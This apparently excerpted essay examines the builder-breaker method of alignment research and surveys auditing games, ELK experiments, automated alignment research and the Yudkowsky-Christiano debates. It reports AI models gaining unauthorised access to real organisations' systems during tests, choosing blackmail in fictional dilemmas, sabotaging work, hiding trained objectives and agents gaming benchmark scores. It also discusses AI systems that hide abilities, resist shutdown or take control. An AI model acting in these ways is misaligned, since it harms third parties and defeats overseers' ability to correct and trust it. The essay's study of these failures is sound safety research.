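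Mechanistic anomaly detection seems to have had this advantage. Winer says the hope sounds sensible in English, but nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined conjecture. When Matolcsi and colleagues disagreed about how often false alarms would occur, Matolcsi wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since there was no algorithm to disagree about. Matolcsi also doubted that any boundary could separate a scheming AI's betrayal from its earlier good behaviour, because the AI would do both to gain power. This objection may be decisive, but neither side could check it without an algorithm.

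The rule that players must supply missing details when asked should stop the method from favouring clean but impractical schemes, but it sets no time limit. A builder can keep believing that a missing definition will be found, and the breaker can't prove that it won't.

Demski warned that attaching numbers to a vague plan can make this worse. One could measure a plan's safety margin by how many of its assumptions can fail with at least one argument for it still holding. If a plan has three assumptions and three arguments that each rely on a different pair, any one assumption can fail and one argument will still hold, so the margin is one. But a researcher can easily raise the margin by accepting weaker arguments, so a plan could have a reported margin of six even if a careful reader would find none of its arguments conclusive.

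A deadline helps because it lets critics judge the research before they can judge the scheme. Winer offers a test of this kind for the underdeveloped part of ARC's plan, saying that good toy examples of structure in simple models of computation would be major progress, while continued failure to find any would be a serious warning sign.

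## How does it differ from red-teaming trained models?

Empirical red-teaming searches for failures by running and probing a trained model. Such a model is never too vague to attack, because anyone with access can run it and see what it does. If a red team finds that a chatbot lies about having finished a task, nobody can dismiss the lie as far-fetched, but the next version of the chatbot may not lie. A breaker's argument that a training method could produce a human simulator applies to every model that developers might train that way, but it doesn't show that any of them would actually be a human simulator.

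| | Builder-breaker game | Empirical red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What people attack | Every system that a scheme could plausibly produce | One trained model, or a few |
| What a success proves | Nothing in the scheme rules out the failure | This model fails in this situation |
| What finding nothing proves | These breakers couldn't think of a failure | These tools didn't reveal one in the cases tried |
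| Main cost | Researchers' time | A trained model, computing power and people to read the results |
| Reach beyond today's systems | Covers systems nobody has built, if the story about them is right | Depends on how closely later models resemble this one |

### Searching for a planted objective

A red team that finds nothing can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor. Researchers can test the search with an auditing game, in which they plant a problem in a model and ask people who don't know what the problem is to investigate. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

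Four teams are too few to tell us much about auditing in general, and nobody can replay the game after learning the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. Working alone under realistic conditions, the agent found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may be too high.

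Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models so they could compare auditing tools on more than one. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to show each behaviour. The versions differed in whether the model learned the behaviour from sample conversations or from documents describing it, and in how the researchers trained it not to admit to the behaviour.

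The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations, far more than human teams could carry out.

Ordinary conversation succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied passages for the model to continue, succeeded in 58.0%. Results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. For the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

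Tools that read a model's internal activity sometimes helped the agent a lot. With one such tool, it detected a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. But the agent often failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool picked up internal activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. A breaker's failure stories could help here because they supply detailed hypotheses to check.

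### What is a clean audit worth?

Success rates like these make it possible to estimate how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance (an invented figure) that a new model has a hidden bad behaviour. An audit that would find such a behaviour 58% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance that the behaviour is there anyway is

(0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 0.095

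or about 10%. If the audit would find the behaviour only 22% of the time, the chance is still about 16%. There is no obvious number to put into this formula for a breaker who has found nothing.

The calculation probably makes the audit look more effective than it would be in practice, because nobody could tell a real auditor which of ten guesses was right. Behaviours that researchers plant with brief extra training may also be easier to find than those that develop during ordinary training. *AuditBench* can't test the assumption about false alarms either, because all its models have something to find.

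*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five models correctly.

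The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence didn't reach its overall report. All five models misbehaved in minor ways, so averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the difference between a clumsy model and a hostile one. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts that the auditor had scored as most worrying. The test was also easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

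### From a story to a trained model

Researchers can sometimes turn a counterexample on paper into an experiment by training a model to have the problem it describes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this for ELK by training 96 models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. For addition questions that mentioned Bob, the models were trained to give the correct sum with its first digit increased by one, so 23 + 45 made 78.

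They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Like the two reporters in the ELK report, a probe that detects the truth and one that detects what the model is about to say perform equally well on the training questions, and only Bob's questions can distinguish them.

Mallen and colleagues measured the chance that a probe would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on Bob's mistakes averaged 0.53, and those trained on correct answers averaged 0.87. The best method covered 75% of the gap between those averages. Methods that used no labels did much worse when trained on a mixture of Alice's and Bob's questions, covering 15% and 36% of the gap.

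The better results were encouraging because training in these models usually led to the truth when it could have led to something else. But the hard case in ELK involves knowledge that people lack. Mallen and colleagues explained that they couldn't test that case directly because nobody would have had the right answers to score the probes against.

In an early example, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity, but described the setting as a proof of concept.

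Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later ran more demanding tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They studied methods that try to get true answers from a model using no human labels, or using labels only for much easier questions. They suspected that earlier datasets had made these methods look better than they were, so they built datasets with three complications that real tasks are likely to have.

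In one test, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a distraction more prominent than the truth, a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, picked at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation, which is presumably less prominent to the model, usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. On a set of political claims, nearly all the methods sorted statements by political leaning when the prompt asked whether they were true.

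Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which at least 99% of the computer commands were safe, as they might be for a developer looking for rare malicious code. Only one method then scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands over malicious ones, on the scale Mallen and colleagues used. That method had learned from a separate set of labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it did well only with the larger of the two models tested. The remaining test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Combining methods sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably across all three complications.

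The agreeing character is a small, ordinary version of the human simulator, since a method that follows it reports what somebody believes rather than what is true. The experiment measured how much this matters for particular methods, which the ELK report couldn't do. It covered only models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and left out some types of training. Canavan and colleagues could see the failures only because they knew the answers. A developer using the same methods on questions nobody can check might not notice a failure until the consequences were serious.

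### A failure that turned up in testing

Findings from trained models can also inform analysis on paper. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. In a September 2026 assessment that also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

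These models did real damage in what they had reason to think was an exercise, whereas earlier worries about testing were mostly that a system would behave well because it suspected a test. A breaker can now use this accident, which involved a few models, to object to any scheme that has a model practise dangerous tasks in simulation, by asking what happens when the model mistakes a real setting for a simulated one. The builder has to explain how the model would recognise the difference, or why it would be safe even if it didn't.

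Confusion about simulations may be only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. The institute later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. A fix that only helped models recognise when a situation is real might therefore not solve the larger problem. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to company staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

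Even recorded failures can be hard to find. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's AI-run search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, which is reassuring only to the extent that the second search was better than the first.

Once a test has revealed a failure, developers can train the model to pass that test without removing the cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how older Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or other serious misconduct in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on it but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being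 in the dilemma.

Developers who train a model on the red team's test cases make the same mistake as a builder who rules out one story without explaining why the scheme failed. A good defence is for red teams to keep some tests that developers never train on. The breaker can similarly change the details of the story and check whether the repair still works.

### What automated researchers can improve

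By 2026, AI agents could do much of this repair work, at least for failures that people knew how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten such failures, including deception, invented facts and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time. They could build on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

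Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, on which a perfect score was 1. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 53% but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by doing well on one test and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

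For each failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the researchers let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

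Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with AI safety experience for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

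The researchers found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. That is easy to recognise when there is a score and a record of what the agent submitted. A new proposal for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) has no such score. Chen and colleagues give ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, and say that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark.

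### AI systems as builders and breakers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the missing score matters even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. They distinguish "crisp" tasks such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, like recognising a bus in a photograph. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people make systematic errors in judging them, because an AI trained on those judgements learns to produce work that people wrongly think is right.

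Suppose an AI's research contains 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. The reviewers find 82 of the 100. If training on their feedback then removes all the obvious errors, the next piece of work has only 10 errors and is much better. But the reviewers find only one of them, so they may think the work is nearly perfect. Human researchers also tend to make errors that other people know to look for, whereas Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some that no person would.

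In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano worries that strategic decisions and conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. If existing alignment methods started to fail, developers might have only months or years to find new ones, and people might not understand an AI's unfamiliar solution quickly enough to trust it. He therefore argues for doing conceptual work now. He isn't against using AI for this work, since ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI and he is hiring someone to automate more of their technical work.

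An AI builder would be especially exposed to this problem. If developers reward it for proposals that human breakers can't defeat, it may learn to write sound proposals, or proposals whose flaws those people overlook. An AI breaker is easier to use safely when its counterexamples are exact. Anyone can check Carey's sums about the faulty robot, or count the steps in Armstrong's grid, without trusting whoever thought of them. People have nothing comparable to check if a breaker reports finding no flaw, and if its counterexample is a story, they still have to judge whether it is plausible.

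Cox (2026), in *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures*, tested AI systems in roles much like these. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o took turns defending and criticising Viral Collaborative Wisdom, Cox's own proposal for treating alignment as a matter of relationship-building rather than control. Each of the six pairings of proposer and critic exchanged 12 messages, for a total of 72. Claude also monitored every exchange and wrote plain-language summaries.

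Cox reports that the critics raised complementary objections. Claude's was about how anyone could distinguish an AI that had developed good values from one that had learned to simulate them, which is close to the ELK problem. Gemini's was about how the scheme would keep AI systems from absorbing people's biases, and GPT-4o's was about whether it could work at the scale and speed of advanced AI. All are sensible, and Claude's could apply to many other proposals.

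However, the experiment gives little evidence that the models are good breakers. Each pairing ran only once, so some of the differences between critics may be chance, and Cox reports that Gemini and GPT-4o both raised the problem of scale. Cox took longer messages in the middle of the dialogues as a sign that the discussion had deepened. The instructions for the last round asked both sides to look for agreement, whereas a breaker should be free to conclude that a proposal has failed. Nobody had established the proposal's flaws beforehand, so nobody could count how many the critics missed.

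An auditing game for proposals would fill that gap. Researchers could give AI breakers some schemes with known flaws and a few that have survived long scrutiny, then count the flaws the breakers find and the false alarms they raise. The flaws would have to be unpublished, because a model may have memorized published ones from its training data. This is a problem for the many broken schemes in the ELK report, which has been public since 2021.

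## What did the public disputes of 2018 to 2022 settle?

The arguments that alignment researchers held in public between 2018 and 2022 also had no known answers to check against. The main breaker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the main builder was Christiano. The disputes settled one forecast about a mathematics contest and some smaller technical points, but not how hard alignment is, partly because the two men disagreed about how much they could infer about the next design from the failure of one.

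### Copies of a person

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, went through an early version of iterated amplification and listed the places where he expected it to break. The scheme starts with a person, H, and a weak AI. The person gets many copies of the AI as assistants, and developers then train a faster AI to do what the whole team does. Copies of the new AI serve as assistants in the next round. In the notation of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*,

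A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

If every round adds some ability and preserves the person's good intentions, the final AI could be very capable and safe. In the version Yudkowsky had heard, the AI learns by imitating people who each work for one day, because developers couldn't collect enough examples of people working for a month.

Yudkowsky objected that a system made up of good people can fail to be good. If each person carries out a few steps of an enormous calculation and nobody sees the whole, their morals have no effect on the result. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they did it by running a program that none of them understood, their good intentions wouldn't carry over to the program.

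This is a specific counterexample to the claim that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. Christiano accepted the counterexample but said he didn't rely on that claim. He thought misalignment came from particular optimisation pressures, so he hoped to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. That can work only if people can split hard thinking into small pieces. He suggested running experiments on simple tasks where his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differed. One sceptical commenter thought that 100,000 scientists working a week each could probably match one working for a year, but doubted that scientists with only ten minutes each could do the same.

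Yudkowsky also asked what happens if the copies are imperfect. The appeal of imitation is that an exact copy of a trustworthy person has no hidden aims, which ordinary training can't guarantee. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Yudkowsky thought that a copy identical to Christiano except for being five IQ points duller would probably be safe, but that a copy that merely seemed human to an inspector could hide anything the inspector couldn't detect. He argued that making a very accurate copy would take an AI cleverer than the person, just as someone much smarter than a pocket calculator still needs pencil and paper to imitate one. Developers would then have to control a dangerous AI before they could start making the copy.

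Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He planned to have a more capable overseer examine each AI's reasoning, and to look for situations where an AI would behave especially badly. If Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible, Christiano would largely accept that his approach was doomed. He had already become pessimistic about one idea from their earlier talks, training a million predictors and discarding the dishonest ones, though he didn't credit Yudkowsky with the change. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would be.

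More broadly, Yudkowsky complained that he couldn't find one consistent version of the scheme that avoided all these problems. In his view, more accurate copies require a more dangerous AI, less accurate ones may hide something, and checking many copies against one another takes too many resources. Christiano thought that rival approaches, including MIRI's, faced the same difficulties. In *Prize for probable problems*, which offered money for criticism of amplification, he wrote that a convincing argument would have to rule out every potential solution to a problem. That is far more than he asks of a breaker in *My research methodology*, where one plausible failure is enough to reject an algorithm. The two standards are consistent, because a failure can rule out a specific algorithm without ruling out every possible repair. But a critic who has already defeated several versions may reasonably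 feel that the approach itself deserves less confidence.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano gave up his main position in 2018, and Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. In 2020, Christiano raised his own objection to amplification, the problem of inaccessible information, which was close to what Yudkowsky had suspected about dividing up thought.

### Can an AI do science without seeking power?

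In late 2021, MIRI published a series of almost unedited chatroom conversations between its researchers and people from other groups. In the first, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed whether an AI could help solve alignment before becoming dangerous. Ngo was the more hopeful of the two.

Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have human-level AI for the first three months to two years. In that time, one of them would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was releasing tiny machines to melt the world's graphics chips, though he said he didn't plan to do this. Ngo suggested a breakthrough in alignment research as a safer act. He argued that evolution had shaped people to seek power, whereas an AI trained on science would have had little practice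 at it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do some reasoning without pursuing its own goals much.

Yudkowsky replied that people overestimate how separate such abilities are. His example was that nobody can build a system that is good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. He thought that science and taking over the world both involve searching for actions that lead to a chosen result, so an AI good enough at one would be close to being good at the other. He gave a general reason to expect failure rather than describing a particular AI scientist and showing how it goes wrong. Ngo answered that there is also an opposite bias, in which people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump together the ones that happen to occur together in humans. Yudkowsky agreed with that.

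The conversation narrowed the disagreement. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-checkable proof could somehow save the world, building an AI mathematician would immediately become the obvious plan, because such an AI might not need to think about the real world at all. But he knew of no pivotal act that needed only a proof. Ngo conceded that one of his early claims about minds that follow rules instead of pursuing outcomes had been far too general. But when Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's theory ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out very little. AI's later success in mathematics therefore doesn't refute him. In their next conversation, according to MIRI's summary, Ngo still doubted that the theory was much use for predicting what such powerful systems would be like.

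Yudkowsky's exchanges with Christiano that autumn were mostly about forecasts. In their September debate, Christiano argued that developers already had more or less the right technology and would scale it up steadily over the coming decades. Yudkowsky expected an unpredictable discovery, followed by a very quick jump to systems that could save or destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named some outcomes he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could collect only when the end of the world was close.

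### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The one question with a convenient deadline was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's probability of a gold medal as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%. Christiano also gave a probability of less than 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

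Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, so the bet could favour one of them only modestly. Christiano counted the credit in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

which means that an observer who had given their forecasts equal weight should now give Yudkowsky's twice as much. If no AI won, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, and should get about 1.1 times as much weight. When a commenter objected that a doubling was too strong for a question neither man had studied carefully, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much.

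Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the problems without entering. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* gives the OpenAI model's score as 35 out of 42. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had asked that only an AI built before the contest count. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

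Christiano's narrower forecast did better that year. By his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was number six, which neither model solved. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the other five were unusually manageable. On a US coach's difficulty scale, only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated medium or below. Christiano had foreseen this possibility, explaining in 2022 that four contests gave AI four chances at an easy set, but his figure was still too low. One commenter had said 30%. Christiano thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, but guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him.

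The result is weak evidence about alignment. Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and noted that he and Yudkowsky seemed optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

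### Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply

In June 2022, Yudkowsky collected his reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin*, which he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He argued, for example, that developers have to succeed on their first try with a really dangerous system, and that they can't all choose to build weaker, safer ones instead. Most of the entries are general reasons to expect failure rather than objections to a particular scheme.

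Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) begins with a long list of agreements. He agreed that AI systems could well take irreversible control and that no existing plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of changes. He also thought there was probably no reward function that an arbitrarily clever AI could safely maximize.

Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky were mostly about what follows from points like these. He accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky was wrong to infer from this that they can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. Yudkowsky often imagined AI systems that hide their abilities until they can strike. Christiano replied that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, so training would select against any that held back.

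Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what training resembles. Yudkowsky compared it to natural selection, which optimised people for spreading their genes but didn't make them care about that goal. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers can shape training on purpose. He guessed that if people were breeding humans for friendliness, and the smartest friendly ones ran the programme, the approach might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans. He said he had stated most of these points without argument, so they show where he differed from Yudkowsky but don't refute him.

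Neither man changed his overall view, although Christiano retracted one claim. He had written that AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they understood most of the world better than people do.

Yudkowsky had suggested that other people's failure to write a list like his showed they were unlikely to contribute much. Christiano answered that the ELK report describes at least ten difficulties comparable in type and severity to the roughly twenty technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, with about half of them appearing in both. They therefore accepted many of the same objections but used them differently. Christiano treated a counterexample as something a scheme still has to handle. His research deals with cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thought much of humanity's chance of survival lay in easier cases. Yudkowsky also predicted that the schemes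 people actually build will fail. That prediction needs a further argument, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky's arguments were too sloppy to justify so much confidence.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team also anonymously recorded how much they agreed with each entry in the list. They often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied, so the number of entries they agreed with doesn't reliably indicate how pessimistic they were. They objected most to the idea that someone has to perform a pivotal act. Their opinions were recorded only once, so they can't show whether the list had changed anyone's mind.

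### Soares on the hard part

In July 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, reviewed other researchers' plans and argued that most missed the hard part of the problem. He expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour, so methods that had worked on weaker systems would fail when they were most needed.

Soares had illustrated a related difficulty in the 2021 conversations, in a passage that MIRI quotes in its summary. A laser that must hit a small, distant target in any weather has to refocus when there is fog and redirect itself when there are mirrors in the way. Similarly, a plan that reliably achieves a difficult goal has to correct for whatever might stop it. People who shut an AI down or change its aims interfere with its plan in much the same way as the fog and the mirrors, so developers are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle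 except their own interference.

This explains why the counterexamples to utility indifference might be more than bad luck, but as an analogy it doesn't show that every design must fail. In his review, Soares applied the same kind of general expectation to one plan after another, so a builder who didn't share that expectation had little to repair. The review didn't end the argument, and five months later Christiano was still defending the use of AI systems to supervise other AI systems.

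### The planner and its supervisor

Christiano held that discussion in writing with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture on 11 December 2022. Alfour was pessimistic because companies were racing to build AGI and because people are bad at working on abstract questions without a lot of measurements. Christiano replied that researchers could measure a lot. For example, he thought they could almost certainly study reward hacking in the lab and check whether their fixes worked.

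Alfour also offered something closer to a counterexample. Suppose researchers have tools that work in the laboratory and read what a model knows from its internal settings. If developers then connect the model to the internet, where it can take notes, part of what it knows will be stored outside the model, and the tools will miss it.

In the scheme they discussed, a planning AI proposes actions and a supervising AI helps people judge them. Alfour asked how the supervisor could judge plans more complex and dangerous than any in its training. Christiano asked in return why the planner would be able to handle such plans if the supervisor could not, since both would belong to the same model and see the same data. Alfour had misunderstood this part of the scheme. After Christiano explained it, Alfour worried instead that a planner that was safe by itself might build, or become part of, a larger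 system that nobody could align.

Christiano thought this only postponed the question. People would judge the planner's proposals partly by their effect on later systems, so either those judgements were wrong or some other step had failed, and he wanted to know which. But he agreed that a model with something as simple as pencil and paper could think in ways that the model alone couldn't, and that the combination could deliberately disempower everyone without anything in the model representing that fact. This supports the example of the note-taking model. Christiano also broadly accepted that methods such as human feedback and interpretability wouldn't help with the wider risk.

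They also differed in their forecasts:

| Question | Christiano | Alfour |
|---|---|---|
| Share of investment that goes to alignment | 5–50%, depending on how severe the risks look | 1–5% |
| Delay because of safety concerns | 3–6 months if the risks are significant but subtle, and 1–2 years in his median bad case | Agreed with these figures |
| Effect of warning signs | Clear evidence persuades the leading developers to slow down | Laboratory evidence doesn't persuade them, and a capable AI waits until it can succeed |

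The gap in the top row is partly about definitions, because Alfour doubted that most spending labelled as alignment would achieve anything. Early in the discussion, Christiano predicted that Alfour would say such spending wasn't real alignment, and Alfour agreed. Nobody can score these forecasts the way they could score the Olympiad bet, because the forecasts have no shared definition or deadline.

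### Why the arguments continued

Yudkowsky's explanation was that people kept inventing the equivalent of perpetual motion machines. He could persuade someone that one design was wrong, but they would return with a more complicated one, until the mistake was too hard for them to follow. He wanted them to see the principle behind all the failures, and thought this would take exercises that he didn't know how to write. One possible exercise was to have people repeatedly try to design an agent that lets them press its shutdown button, and to show them how each attempt fails.

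Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding its flaw because a precise and well-tested law rules it out. Yudkowsky had no such law for minds, and said he had repeatedly failed to explain his principle. The exercises might teach people to share his intuition, but that wouldn't show the intuition was right.

Christiano blamed the lack of careful written arguments. He compared the situation to two mathematicians with different hunches about a theorem, who should settle it by the ordinary rules of proof. If twenty years of evidence really supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking, Christiano expected him to predict better than people who didn't share it, and offered to compete on any questions Yudkowsky chose. He also thought that people with Yudkowsky's views hadn't engaged productively with their critics, and that Yudkowsky couldn't describe an opponent's position well enough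 to pass for someone who held it. In 2018, Yudkowsky had said much the same about his own grasp of Christiano's view.

Christiano's most useful criticism was that Yudkowsky readily assumed some clever AI would find a way to cause trouble, but took the failure of a few known techniques as a sign that people wouldn't find a way to prevent it. MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, for instance, was weak evidence that none exists, because so few people had tried.

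Yudkowsky didn't think alignment was impossible, however. He told Ngo that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple methods that work. He claimed that people wouldn't find such methods before someone built a system that killed them. That is a forecast about how quickly researchers will learn, so no counterexample to a particular scheme can establish it.

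## How do incentives shape proposers and critics?

A builder's scheme has to work in every plausible case, while a breaker needs to find only one case where it fails. Christiano considered this an advantage because researchers can reject bad ideas quickly, but it also affects which role people want. If colleagues give as much credit for an objection as for the scheme it defeats, anyone who wants a reputation will do better by writing objections. Researchers may then publish fewer schemes, or keep them too vague to refute.

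### What an objection costs

The gap in effort between proposers and critics is smaller for people who don't know the problem yet. One reader with a background in machine learning and alignment needed about five hours to become very familiar with the ELK report, then one hour to think of a rough proposal and a counterexample to it, which Christiano later helped to clarify. An ELK report co-author guessed that reading it carefully would take ten hours and working out an entry another ten, with a 50% chance of a $5,000 prize, or an expected $125 an hour. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, warned in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that most players would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. Once someone has learned the background, a rough scheme and an objection to it can both be quick to produce, but a scheme that survives objections takes much more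 work.

A critic who studies a scheme for a week and finds nothing wrong has done useful work but has little to publish. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research gives little reward for negative results and adversarial critique. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do, so the result probably reflects how papers are released more than whether anyone checks them later.

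Builders may hold back work that they consider too informal to publish. One researcher said that an essay setting out a mathematical research agenda for alignment would probably have appeared much later, or never, without a prize to enter, because of a reluctance to publish anything without non-trivial theorems.

### A prize for showing that a plan is doomed

In March 2018, Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification would fail. Entrants to the contest, *Prize for probable problems*, had to post a link by 20 April and could submit work they had already published. Christiano would pick one to three favourites and didn't promise that his decisions would be defensible. He also said the contest wasn't meant to be fair, since he hadn't explained his ideas clearly enough for people to refute them easily, even if the ideas were completely wrong.

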